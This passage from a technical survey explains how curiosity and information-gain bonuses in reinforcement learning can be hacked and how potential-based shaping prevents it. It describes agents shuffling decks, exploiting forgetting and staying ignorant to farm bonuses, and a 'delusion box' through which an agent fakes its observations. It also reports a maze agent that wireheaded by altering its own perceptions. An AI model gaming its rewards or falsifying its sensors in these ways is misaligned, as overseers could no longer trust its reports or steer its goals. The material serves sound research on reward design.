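The starting entropy must also be finite. If a coin's chance of heads could be any number between 0 and 1, all equally likely, the expected total information gain has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly, to about 3.0 nats after a thousand flips and 6.5 after a million. Discounting makes the total finite here, but Sun and colleagues show that discounting can fail to do so if ever larger sources of information become available fast enough. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, avoid the problem for their agent Inq by making the starting probabilities of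 environments fall slightly faster with complexity, which gives the belief finite entropy. They prove that Inq's probability of exploring then goes to zero.

### Shuffling the deck

A designer may want a bonus for learning about things that change, such as where people are in a building. But if the agent can cause the changes, it can make itself uncertain again and get the bonus for resolving that uncertainty.

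Suppose a robot repeatedly shuffles a deck of 52 cards and looks at the top card. Each look resolves $\log_2 52\approx 5.7$ bits of uncertainty, so if shuffling and looking take one step each, the robot gains about 2.85 bits per step indefinitely. If the information bonus has a weight above about 0.35 per bit, this earns more reward than a job that earns 1 per step. Turning over the whole deck after each shuffle, one card per step, raises the gain to about 4.3 bits per step.

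The deck differs from a television showing static because, once the robot has shuffled, the top card is a fact about the world, and looking at it reduces the entropy of the robot's belief. A bonus for information gain can therefore ignore static and still reward card-shuffling, depending on what the gain is about. The table is for an ideal learner that already knows the shuffles are fair and has seen every card many times.

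| Bonus | Bits for each shuffle and look |
|---|---|
| Surprisal | 5.7 |
| Information gain or Bayesian surprise about the top card | 5.7 |
| Fall in entropy about the top card, minus the rise from shuffling | 0 |
| Information gain about how the deck behaves | 0 |
| Ensemble disagreement, learning progress or random network distillation | 0 |

One way to prevent this is to reward only information about fixed parameters, the rules by which the environment works. The knowledge-seeking agents in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* are rewarded this way, and shuffling a deck earns them nothing because it doesn't change how decks behave. But this remedy fails the first condition for a guarantee. An agent that knows how lotteries work gets no bonus for hearing who won, so the square-root agent will again refuse the news.

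The distinction between rules and changing facts also depends on how the designer sets up the hypotheses. An agent might treat the results of all future shuffles as fixed but unknown, like the recording of a million random bits in the discussion of noise. Every card then gives the agent information about a fixed unknown. The entropy bound still holds, but it is now 5.7 bits times the number of shuffles the agent could ever make.

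A better remedy is to count rises in entropy as well as falls. The robot then loses 5.7 bits when it shuffles a deck whose top card it knows and regains them when it looks, so its net bonus is zero. It still gets a bonus for looking at a card that someone else has shuffled. A robot whose job is to shuffle does incur a small penalty, but it loses at most 5.7 bits in total if it never looks, because it can't become more uncertain about the top card of a well-shuffled deck.

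The designer could also cap the total bonus. But with a cap of 100 bits, the robot can use up the whole allowance on cards in 18 looks, and it then earns no bonus for observing anything else. A separate cap for each subject would help, provided the designer can list the subjects in advance.

The card example is a calculation, but Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, observed an agent creating variety in a similar way. Their agent could pull any of 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10. When they added a bonus for the entropy of its last ten pulls, the agent kept switching between the winning lever and the others. This raised its total reward, including the bonus, but lowered its task reward. When they instead based the bonus on how many different levers the agent had tried so far, a number that can't exceed 100, the agent settled on the winning lever.

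### Forgetting

If a neural network computes the bonus, uncertainty can return even when nothing has changed in the environment. Training a network on new data can erase what it learned from old data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The forgotten places then look new, and the agent earns a bonus for visiting them again.

*Never Forget* (2019) describes an experiment with the 2017 prediction-error method of Pathak and colleagues. The experimenters recorded the agent's bonus at each location on a game map. Later in training, the bonus for paths the agent had already explored sometimes rose suddenly, and the agent explored them again, although the game gave no reward for doing so. A bonus based on predicting the apparent motion between successive images didn't show this problem in the same test.

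*Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) explains why researchers had overlooked this. Most test environments return the agent to the start after each episode, so the network keeps training on the early states. The paper proposes dividing the environment into parts, each with its own prediction network, so that learning about one part is less likely to erase what was learned about another.

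These experiments show that forgetting can raise the bonus, but not that an agent forgets deliberately. An ordinary learner can still exploit forgetting without understanding it, because it repeats whatever has earned reward. Suppose a network forgets each of two rooms as soon as it trains on the other. If every return to a forgotten room earns a bonus of 1, the agent can earn 1 per step forever by walking back and forth. Neither room changes, so a network with a better memory would soon have nothing left to learn there.

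In this way, an agent can exploit any bonus based on a network that forgets, including random network distillation, learning progress, ensemble disagreement and approximate Bayesian surprise. Using a table of exact visit counts or an exact Bayesian belief prevents this, but neither is practical for camera images.

Returning to a forgotten skill can help an agent that needs to keep its skills. In *CURIOUS* (2018), an agent learned several skills, such as pushing a cube or picking it up, and chose which to practise based on its learning progress in each. When it forgot a skill it had mastered, the measured progress for that skill rose, so the agent practised it again. This becomes hacking when the agent keeps losing and recovering the same skill.

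### Keeping the model poor

An agent can also collect more bonus by never learning something. Suppose a row of lights flashes in a code that the agent's network can't work out by itself, and a card beside the lights explains the code. Until the agent reads the card, its prediction error gives it a bonus of 0.25 per flash. Reading the card gives it a single bonus of 1, but the network then predicts every flash and the bonuses stop. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching the lights without ever reading the card yields a total discounted bonus of 25, so the agent leaves the card unread.

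Looking at the card carries no task penalty, and the card is the most informative thing in the room. The agent declines to look only because of the bonus that was supposed to make it look. This violates the first condition more directly than the noisy television did, because the television's bonus only made looking at other things less attractive, while here the information itself removes a source of future bonuses.

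A surprisal bonus has the same defect. An exact information-gain bonus doesn't, because the undiscounted total is the same whether the agent learns the code at once or bit by bit, and discounting favors learning it at once. The example is hypothetical, but the behavior follows directly from rewarding an error that the agent can remove.

### Choosing data that inflate the gain

Unlike an exact Bayesian, a careless learner can plan to swing its own beliefs back and forth. Suppose two newspaper articles give equally strong evidence on opposite sides of a question. The first moves a belief from 50% to 90%, and the second moves it back. An exact Bayesian gains nothing by rereading them. A learner that treats each reading as new evidence collects 1.27 bits of Bayesian surprise every time it reads the pair, the same amount that the heads and tails produced. Because it chooses what to read, it can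 repeat this forever.

This too is a calculation, not an observed behaviour. The problem affects any bonus that rewards the size of each update when the updates are unsound. Rewarding the net fall in entropy prevents this particular loop, because the rise cancels the fall. One-step learning progress has a related weakness, which let a program with a running estimate keep receiving a bonus from a fair coin.

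Lidayan and colleagues propose a more general remedy. The program tests the model on a fixed set of observations and gives a bonus only when accuracy exceeds its previous best, equal to the increase over that best. Suppose accuracy starts at 0.6, rises to 0.8, falls to 0.5, returns to 0.8 and then reaches 0.9. A bonus for every improvement would total $0.2+0.3+0.1=0.6$, even though the model has improved by only 0.3 overall. The bonus for exceeding the previous best is 0.2 for the first improvement, nothing for the recovery and 0.1 for the last step. Its total can never exceed 0.4, because accuracy starts at 0.6 and cannot rise above 1.

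An experiment in MountainCar tested rewarding an agent for setting records. A bonus at every step for the car's distance from the bottom of the valley first helped the agent move further, but eventually taught it to avoid the goal, because reaching the goal ended the episode and the bonus. A bonus based on a smoothed record of the greatest distance helped the agent reach the goal sooner. Neither bonus was for information, but the experiment shows how rewarding position at every step can lead to hacking that rewarding progress avoids.

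A fixed test set gives no bonus for learning about anything it leaves out, and once the model does well on it, the agent has no further reason to learn. Lidayan and colleagues suggest refreshing the set regularly between training updates. But if scoring starts over with each new set, an agent that can let its model deteriorate just before the change will start from a lower score and have more to gain. The designer could prevent this by using a saved copy of the best earlier model to set the starting score.

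### A device that falsifies observations

So far the agent has chosen what to observe, but its observations have been real. A capable agent might instead alter its sensors. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau argued that most agents would do this if they could, but that a knowledge-seeking agent would not.

They imagine a "delusion box" between the world and the agent. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a program for the box. The box applies the program to the real signal and passes the result to the agent. At first the box leaves the signal unchanged.

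An agent that maximises reward programs the box to show the highest possible reward. If the reward it gets without using the box averages 0.5 out of 1, the argument implies that it will do this by the time it is two-thirds sure it has such a box. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations fakes the observations, and an agent rewarded for correct predictions shows itself something predictable.

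The knowledge-seeking agent wants its history of observations to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some distant date. The argument about it runs as follows:

1. The agent wrote the program, so if the program ignores the real signal, the agent can work out in advance what the box will show.
2. The result is consistent with every possible world that contains a box, so it rules out none of them.
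3. Real observations do rule out some of those worlds.
4. The box would block the real observations, so using it constantly would leave the agent knowing less.

For example, if there are 1,024 equally likely worlds, real observations can give the agent up to 10 bits of information about which one it is in, while a fabricated display gives it none.

Ring and Orseau argue for this but don't prove it. Their argument assumes a deterministic environment and an ideal agent that plans with full knowledge of it, and they expect a learning agent to come to behave the same way. They claim only that the agent won't use the box "consistently".

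The conclusion also holds for exact information gain in worlds with chance, including for the agent that Orseau and colleagues later designed for them. Once the agent receives the real signal, it can apply any program to it that the box could, so it never needs the box to learn something. But using the box doesn't always mean learning less. Once the agent knows everything it can find out, it is indifferent to the box, just as Good's agent was indifferent to a useless observation.

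The argument also applies only to the bonus. Most of this discussion concerns agents that maximise $r+\beta b$, and the reward $r$ is as easy to fake as before. Such an agent could program the box to replace the reward and leave the rest of the signal alone, so that it collects false reward as well as real information. In Aslanides's maze, a Bayesian agent was looking for the dispenser until it came within planning range of a tile that would alter its perceptions. It went straight to the tile. After that, everything it perceived carried the maximum reward, and it lost interest in the dispenser. That agent sought reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim about knowledge-seekers.

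### When the knowledge-seeker is a network

The first step of Ring and Orseau's argument fails for a learned approximation. A network can't necessarily predict a program's output, even if the agent wrote the program. A few lines of code can turn a counter into pictures with no visible pattern. An exact agent could predict every picture, but a network would predict each one poorly, and each would differ from those it was trained on, so the box would keep producing both prediction-error and random network distillation bonuses.

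Other bonuses would need different programs. For learning progress, the box could show one simple pattern until the network had learned it, then replace it with another. For ensemble disagreement, it could search for pictures on which the models disagree. For approximate Bayesian surprise, it could show whatever changes the network's weights most. An agent would need a lot of skill to find these programs, and the argument for them is theoretical. But the forgetting experiments show that such bonuses depend on the network's flaws as well as on the world.

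An agent with access to its own memory can also reset its belief about the 1,024 worlds, learn the same 10 bits again and collect another bonus. Ring and Orseau's agent has no incentive to do this, because it values what it will know at a future date, not the sum of its gains along the way. The two are equal in expectation, by the telescoping sum, if the unknown is fixed and memory stays intact, but they differ when the agent can erase what it knows.

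Rewarding only the final state of the belief isn't safe either if the agent can edit the belief. It could pick one of the worlds at random and record complete certainty in it. The entropy would fall from 10 bits to zero, but the agent would be wrong 1,023 times out of 1,024. A test of the belief against the truth, like the reward that Bachman and colleagues gave their question-asking agents, would expose this. For that, someone other than the agent must know the answers, keep them out of its reach and run the test.

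Another proposal is to define the agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its raw observations, so that a false display has no value in itself. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but replies that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems, such as trying to dry its hair with a pistol. That is a fair reply for most goals, because they give the agent good reason to correct its model. It is less reassuring for information bonuses, some of which reward the agent for its model's mistakes.

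## Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

An agent has an incentive to hack a bonus only if it can raise its total bonus. A designer can remove that incentive by making the total the same whatever the agent does. The task reward alone then determines which policy is best, as it did before the bonus was added. The remaining use of such a bonus is less obvious.

### Potential-based shaping

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm taught a robot to ride a bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for moving closer to the goal but didn't penalize it for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward on one half of each circle.

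Ng, Harada and Russell published a remedy in 1999. The designer gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays a bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ of

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal and $\gamma=1$, the cyclist earns 2 for riding two metres closer and loses 2 for riding back. In general, the discounted bonuses along any path add up to

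$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The potentials in between cancel, as the entropies did in the telescoping sum for information gain. If the task goes on forever, with a discount factor below 1 and a bounded potential, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent can't affect. The bonus changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

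In a task that ends, the last term doesn't vanish, so the agent gets a bonus that depends on where it stops. Grześ solved this in 2017 by setting the potential to zero when the task ends.

Such a bonus can still speed up learning. Ng and colleagues used the true long-run value of each state as the potential, and their program learned to navigate a grid faster. But a potential that depends only on the state can't reward an agent for what it learns. When an agent listens at the tiger's doors, the state doesn't change, so the potential doesn't either. Eck and colleagues therefore extended the idea in 2016 to potentials that depend on the agent's belief.

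### Counting what the agent has learned as part of the state

Lidayan and colleagues let the potential depend on everything the agent has experienced. They treat learning as planning in a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, whose state combines the agent's physical situation $s$ with the history $h$ of every state, action and reward so far. A learning algorithm is a policy for this process, since it picks an action for each situation and history. The best algorithm earns the most reward on average over the worlds the agent might be in, including reward earned while it is still learning.

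They split the value of a situation and history into two parts:

$$V^*(s,h)=\underbrace{V^*(s,h)-V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{information}}+\underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{opportunity}},$$

where $h_0$ is the history at the start. The value of opportunity is what the situation would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing. The value of information is the difference that the agent's experience makes.

In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed that yields 21 per step. There is a 0.1 probability that a nearby bush yields 150 per step, and otherwise it yields nothing. Each move between the plants reduces the reward by 5. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420, while trying the bush and returning if it is empty is worth 600. A learner that plans as if its beliefs will never change compares 420 for staying with 280 for moving to the bush for good, so it stays and never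 finds out whether the bush yields anything.

Once the caterpillar is at the bush but hasn't eaten, its prospects are worth 637. They rise to 3,000 if it finds food and fall to 394 if it doesn't, so by this definition the information is worth 2,363 or −243. Good's theorem allows a single result to have negative value because it concerns the average over possible results, which is about 18 here and can't be negative for an ideal planner.

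Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus leaves the best learning algorithm unchanged in every problem if and only if it has the form

$$F(h_t)=\gamma\,\Phi(h_t)-\Phi(h_{t-1})$$

for some potential $\Phi$ on histories. The "if" half is the same cancellation as before. For the other half, they take any bonus without this form and construct a problem in which it misleads the agent:

1. They define a potential from the total bonus the agent would collect by repeating one fixed action forever.
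2. Since the bonus isn't potential-based, it must differ from the one this potential would give on at least one step. Call the difference $\Delta$, and suppose it is positive.
3. They build a world in which the agent chooses once between that step and the fixed action, and after that only the fixed action is available and earns no task reward.
4. They make the fixed action pay $\Delta/2$ more in task reward, so it is the better choice.
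5. The bonus favors the other choice by $\Delta$, which outweighs the $\Delta/2$, so an agent that counts the bonus chooses wrongly.

So a bonus for surprisal, visit counts or discounted information gain will mislead even an ideal learner in some problem. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, because the misleading problem is constructed for the particular bonus. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that wider classes of bonus than potential-based ones can also preserve the best policy when the bonus has additional structure, although people sometimes read results of this kind as requiring every useful bonus to be potential-based.

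### Entropy reduction and the last term

Lidayan and colleagues point out that information gain, measured as the fall in the entropy of the agent's belief, already has the required form when the discount factor is 1. The potential is minus the entropy, so the bonus for each step is $H_{t-1}-H_t$.

With a discount factor below 1, an ordinary entropy bonus isn't potential-based, and it favors learning sooner. If $\gamma=0.9$, learning 1 bit now is worth 1, while learning it one step later is worth 0.9. The potential-based version is $H_{t-1}-\gamma H_t$. With this bonus, an agent that starts with 1 bit of uncertainty gets a discounted total of 1 whether it learns the answer at once, for a single bonus of 1, or never learns it and gets 0.1 at every step. To make the total independent of what the agent does, the designer has to reward the agent for staying ignorant.

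In a finite task with no discounting, the bonuses add up to $H_0-H_T$, so their total depends on how uncertain the agent is at the end. Suppose an agent has 1 bit of uncertainty about how a coin is bent and can flip it once before the task ends. Flipping reduces its uncertainty by 0.531 bits on average. If the designer sets the final potential to zero, the last step adds a bonus equal to the remaining uncertainty, which is 0.469 bits on average if the agent flipped the coin and 1 bit if it didn't, so the total is 1 bit in both cases.

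An undiscounted entropy bonus can therefore influence an ideal planner only through its last term. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* defines one policy as exploring strictly better than another if the first policy's history can be used to simulate whatever the second would have seen, but not the reverse. It shows that when there are finitely many possible worlds, each with positive probability, undiscounted information gain always gives the better explorer a higher total. If the designer cancels the last term, all policies get the same total.

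If the last term is kept, a large enough bonus weight still makes an agent choose the shop catalogue over the note about the prize, but removing that term makes the agent read the note, as it would with no bonus.

Planning only a limited number of steps ahead also leaves a last term uncancelled. Lidayan and colleagues show that this term reduces the reward an agent collects over a planning horizon of $k$ steps by at most $2\gamma^k\Phi_{\max}$, where $\Phi_{\max}$ is the potential's largest absolute value. With $\gamma=0.9$, a 20-step horizon and potentials between −1 and 1, the loss is at most about 0.24.

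### Potentials that only rise

Lidayan and colleagues also propose a compromise that keeps the last term but makes it harmless in the long run. The potential must be bounded and must never fall during training. One example is the number of different levers an agent has tried. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising. After that, no policy can gain much by raising it further, so the policy with the highest total reward, including the bonus, is nearly the best for the task.

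The designer can't tell in advance when that point will come, and until then the bonus can still distract the agent. Lidayan and colleagues count information gain among the bonuses that naturally fit this class. That seems too generous, because the agent's current entropy can rise, as it did after the contrary report in an earlier example. A record of the lowest entropy so far would qualify instead.

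### Experiments with levers, a car and a television

The clearest test of the theorem about learning algorithms used two levers, one paying 90% of the time and the other 10%. Lidayan and colleagues trained a small neural network to work out within ten pulls which lever was better, which could change with each new game. Without a bonus, the network tried both levers too often at first and improved slowly. They then added a bonus whose potential was the number of times the network had pulled whichever lever paid first, set to zero after the tenth pull. With this bonus, the network improved sooner and still reached the best strategy.

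When the same number was added directly to the reward as a bonus, the network never learned the best policy. If the poor lever happened to give a reward first, the network earned the most by pulling it repeatedly, whatever rewards it gave afterwards. The comparison supports the theorem, but it isn't evidence that a potential-based bonus makes an agent explore more, because this bonus discouraged exploration.

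Their test with 100 levers is closer to that question, because the bonus for the number of different levers tried made the agent explore more than it did without one.

In Mountain Car, besides the two distance bonuses already described, they tried ordinary potential-based shaping using the car's current distance from the bottom of the valley. It did no harm but didn't help either, so a bonus can preserve the best policy without making it easier to find. They suggest it didn't help because the car has to roll back to build up speed, and the bonus penalises it each time it rolls back.

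The last example converts Pathak and colleagues' 2017 prediction-error bonus. The world is a row of eight states with the only reward at the far end. Near the start, the agent can watch a "television", an action that moves it at random between two neighbouring states. With a large enough weight on the original bonus, the agent reliably learned to watch the television and collected almost no reward.

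They replaced the bonus with two potentials. One measured how unfamiliar the current state was to a fixed model. The other was a smoothed record of how accurately the agent's model had predicted a fixed set of transitions. The agent then reached the reward sooner than with no bonus and didn't get stuck. Each potential also helped on its own.

But they chose the fixed model's errors by hand: 0 at the start, 1 in the next three states and 3 in the last four. That potential rises towards the reward, so it is not surprising that the agent found it quickly. The experiment shows convincingly that the television no longer held the agent, but it shows much less about how well an agent with the converted bonus would explore a world whose layout the designer didn't know.

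### Taking the bonus back

Designers who already have a curiosity bonus may not want to invent a potential. Forbes and colleagues offer a mechanical conversion called potential-based intrinsic motivation. The agent receives its bonuses $F_n$ as usual until the last step of an episode of $N$ steps, when the program replaces the bonus with

$$-\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}F_n .$$

The deduction in the last step cancels all the bonuses the agent has received, and is scaled up to offset discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 in the first step of a 100-step episode leads to a deduction of about 2.7 in the last, so the discounted total is zero. The proof requires each bonus to depend only on what the agent has done so far. Prediction error and random network distillation satisfy this condition, but most empowerment bonuses don't, because they depend on later actions.

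A large deduction at the end can teach a learner that places it reaches late are bad, which discourages exploration. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tried subtracting the average bonus at each step, so that neither the bonuses nor the final deduction would be skewed in one direction.

Their more general method, Generalized Reward Matching, lets the designer choose when to deduct each bonus. The program must deduct every bonus exactly once and never before the agent receives it. With a ten-step delay, it deducts each bonus ten steps after the agent receives it, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. Forbes and colleagues prove that this method covers every potential-based bonus that preserves the best policy.

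They tested it in DoorKey, a small grid game from the MiniGrid collection, where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The bonus was largest for places the agent had rarely visited in the current episode. In the harder setting, delaying the goal by one step lowered its value by at most 0.005, while staying in the same place for a second step gave a bonus of 0.0125, so the agent could get more reward by delaying. The table gives the average number of steps per episode at the end of training, where an agent that never finds the goal averages close to the limit of 640.

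| Treatment of the bonus | Easier setting (γ = 0.99) | Harder setting (γ = 0.995, weight 0.025) |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | 634.8 |
| Never taken back | 37.3 | 62.0 |
| Taken back at the end | 37.1 | 634.7 |
| Taken back at the end, average subtracted | 36.4 | 51.2 |
| Taken back after ten steps | 37.4 | 37.6 |
| Taken back after ten steps, average subtracted | 36.8 | 38.0 |
| Taken back after one step | 36.2 | 35.7 |
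| Taken back after one step, average subtracted | 36.9 | 37.5 |

In the harder setting, the agent needed a bonus to find the goal, but with the ordinary bonus it took about 25 more steps than necessary. Taking the bonus back after ten steps removed nearly all of those extra steps, and the agent learned about five times as fast as with the ordinary bonus. This is good evidence that the conversion can work, though each figure seems to come from a single training run.

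The proof shows that all the converted bonuses preserve the best policy, but not that an agent will learn it. In the rows for taking the bonus back at the end, one agent never learned to reach the goal and the other still took a longer route than necessary. The same problem appeared in a task where an agent walks along a cliff and needs no bonus. After 5,000 episodes, only three of the eight versions reliably took the shortest path: the one with no bonus and the two that took the bonus back after one step.

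*Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) compared three bonuses on MiniGrid with and without Generalized Reward Matching, which reduced reward hacking in only some of the scenarios. The bonuses raised rewards early in training but also changed how the agents played. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) found a milder distortion in another MiniGrid game, about crossing a series of rooms. In the smallest version, where exploration wasn't difficult, an agent with a prediction-error bonus finished slightly below one without it. The bonus kept rewarding the agent for turning on the spot, and in larger versions it spent more of its time turning.

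The conversion has been harder to extend beyond these settings. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that Generalized Reward Matching works only for tasks that end. The later *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) replaces the restrictions on the bonus with corrections during training. Lidayan and colleagues object more fundamentally to cancelling all bonuses at the end of an episode, because what the agent learned doesn't lose its value then. This is fair if the potential is supposed to measure knowledge. But if some of the bonus isn't cancelled, the agent may again have a reason to prefer a policy that is worse for the task.

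### Why a bonus that cancels can still help

A bonus that is fully cancelled by later penalties leaves the best policy unchanged, but it still changes the behavior of an agent that learns about the bonus before it learns about the penalties.

The myopic agent with ten pulls never tries the unknown lever because it compares 0.6 with 0.5. Suppose the potential is 0 until the agent tries that lever, 0.2 afterwards, and 0 after the last pull, with no discounting. Trying the unknown lever on the first pull then looks worth 0.7, so the agent tries it, and its average total task reward over the ten pulls rises from 6 to 7.7. The agent loses the added 0.2 on the last pull, whichever lever it chooses.

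An ideal planner tries the unknown lever with or without the bonus. The caterpillar that plans as if its beliefs won't change still stays on the weed if it can forecast every bonus and deduction that each plan would bring, because they cancel out for each plan. The bonus helps only if the learner also overlooks some of the deductions.

Most practical learners overlook the deductions, at least for a while, because they estimate values from rewards they have already received. Forbes and colleagues rely on this when they delay the deductions. With a long delay, the agent takes longer to discover that the bonus has no net value, but it may also take longer to unlearn the habits it learned from the bonus. A delay of ten steps seems to have balanced these effects well in DoorKey, but there is no general rule for choosing the delay.

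The proof guarantees that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but the bonus can still change the learner's decisions during learning. If the potential for trying the unknown lever were 0.7 instead of 0.2, the myopic agent would try it even if it knew that the lever gave no reward.

### Preserving an aversion to information

The same cancellation is a problem for an agent that declines information because it dislikes knowing. With an even chance of winning, the square-root agent values looking at its lottery result today at 0.5 and waiting until tomorrow's announcement at 0.707. In the earlier calculation, a bonus weight of about 0.30 per nat made it look, but the bonus applied only to looking and not to hearing the announcement. An undiscounted bonus for every fall in entropy applies to both. Looking today is then worth about 0.71, but waiting is worth about 0.92, because the agent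 gets the same 0.21 bonus tomorrow. A larger weight adds the same amount to both options, so no weight can make the agent look today.

The point holds for recursive preferences in general. Suppose the agent values its prospects by

$$V(h)=\max_a\Big[r(h,a)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\big(V(h')\big)\Big],$$

where $h'$ is the history after the next step. The certainty equivalent, CE, is the sure value that the agent considers as good as the uncertain one. In the Kreps–Porteus form that Stanca uses, the agent transforms each possible value with a function, takes the average and reverses the transformation. An ordinary reward-maximiser just takes the average.

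The designer adds a potential-based bonus so that the part that depends on the next history goes inside the certainty equivalent:

$$\tilde V(h)=\max_a\Big[r(h,a)-\Phi(h)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\tilde V(h')+\Phi(h')\big)\Big].$$

The potential is zero after the last step, so $\tilde V=V$ there. The rest follows by working backwards. If $\tilde V(h')=V(h')-\Phi(h')$ for every possible next history, then the potential inside the brackets cancels in each outcome separately, so the certainty equivalent is applied to the same values as before. This gives $\tilde V(h)=V(h)-\Phi(h)$. Since $\Phi(h)$ doesn't depend on which action the agent is about to take, subtracting it doesn't change the agent's ranking of actions. The argument requires only that CE depend on those values and their probabilities, so it covers agents that like early news, dislike it or don't care.

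For example, let $\gamma=0.5$ and $\mathrm{CE}(x)=\ln E[e^x]$, and suppose the agent will receive 0 or 2 with equal probability in two periods. It can learn the result after one period or at the end:

$$\text{after one period: } \tfrac12\ln\frac{1+e}{2}\approx 0.310 \qquad\qquad \text{at the end: } \tfrac14\ln\frac{1+e^2}{2}\approx 0.358$$

The agent prefers to wait. Now let the potential be the information the agent has gained, which is 0.693 nats once it knows the result and returns to zero at the end. If the agent learns early, it gets a bonus of 0.693 with the news and loses it in the following period, after discounting by the same factor. Learning early is still worth 0.310 and waiting 0.358, and multiplying the potential by a thousand would change neither value.

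The designer could instead add the average next potential outside the certainty equivalent, so that the bonus at each step is $\gamma E[\Phi(h')]-\Phi(h)$. For an ordinary reward-maximiser the two versions are the same. For other agents they can differ, because a later deduction then enters the certainty equivalent without the potential that would have offset it. Suppose the potential is 1 when the agent knows that it will receive nothing, and 0 otherwise. Learning early now brings an immediate bonus of 0.25 and a deduction of 1 after bad news, so that the possible values after one period are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. The early result is worth

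$$0.25+\tfrac12\ln\frac{e^{-1}+e}{2}\approx 0.467,$$

compared with 0.358 for waiting, so the agent now wants to know early. It does so because this certainty equivalent favors gambles, and the deduction made the gamble larger. An agent that dislikes gambles would respond differently to the same bonus.

Moving the bonus outside the certainty equivalent can overcome the aversion, but only because the terms no longer cancel, and that cancellation protected the original preferences. If the designer wants the agent to have the aversion, no bonus can remove it and also leave those preferences intact. A designer who considers the aversion a fault has no reason to insist on a bonus that preserves it.

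A bonus that fully cancels does not make even an ordinary reward-maximiser more willing to observe. If the agent was indifferent between looking at its lottery ticket and not looking, it remains indifferent. The ideal form of EIPO picks the policy with the largest bonus among those with the highest task reward, so it would at least break that tie in favor of looking.

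## Information rewards in language-model agents

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. As an agent, it acts through that text, for example by asking a user a question, querying a search engine or calling another program. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and information rewards for these agents usually start from those probabilities because the model has no explicit belief whose entropy a designer could measure.

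### Why outcomes alone give little reason to ask

Designers often train such agents with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and a program gives each attempt $i$ a score $R_i$ for its outcome. The attempt's advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)} .$$

Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

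Suppose a customer wants to change an order but hasn't given its number. In two of five attempts the agent asks for the number and then enters it wrongly, and in the other three it guesses. All five fail, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from asking. If one of the guesses had been right, the attempts where the agent asked would have received a negative advantage, and training would have made asking less likely.

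*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often all attempts in a group got the same score early in training. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this happened in 31% of groups on joint programming tasks, 38% on a set of conversational tasks and 76% on long customer-service tasks. Training on outcomes alone therefore leaves the agent with the blindness described earlier.

### Paying for replies that change the next action

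Kong and colleagues' method, also called InfoPO, pays for a question if the reply changes what the agent does next:

1. The model makes five attempts at a task, and the program scores each outcome.
2. For each turn, the program takes the action that the agent went on to choose and calculates its probability twice. The first calculation includes the user's reply, and the second replaces the reply with "No information found."
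3. The difference between the two log-probabilities, averaged over the action's tokens, is the information reward for that turn.
4. The program standardises these rewards within the group, as GRPO does with outcomes, and adds them to the outcome advantage with a variable weight.

If $y_1,\dots,y_L$ are the tokens of the next action, $h$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the reply and $\varnothing$ is the placeholder, the reward is

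$$r^{\text{info}}=\frac1L\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(\ln\pi(y_k\mid h,o,y_{<k})-\ln\pi(y_k\mid h,\varnothing,y_{<k})\Big).$$

An agent that asks for an order number and then enters it gets a large reward, because it was very unlikely to write that number without the reply. If the reply raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, that token adds $\ln 4\approx1.39$ to the reward. Calculating the reward needs no extra conversations, but training took about 1.63 times as long on average.

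The combined advantage is

$$\hat A=A^{\text{outcome}}+\beta\,g\,A^{\text{info}},\qquad g=\frac{1}{1+e^{\sigma/T}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome scores in the group and $T$ is a constant. When all outcomes are equal, $g$ is 0.5 and only the information reward guides learning. When outcomes differ, this "gate" gives the information reward less weight. How much less depends on $T$. In the customer-service tasks $T$ was 0.05, so two successes in five attempts would shut the gate almost completely. In the other tasks it was 0.5, and the same result would lower $g$ only to about a quarter.

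Standardising the rewards breaks the first condition for a guarantee, because it can discourage informative questions. If three turns have gains of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, their information advantages are about −0.84, −0.56 and 1.40. Training then discourages the first two questions because the third gained more, even though all three replies were informative.

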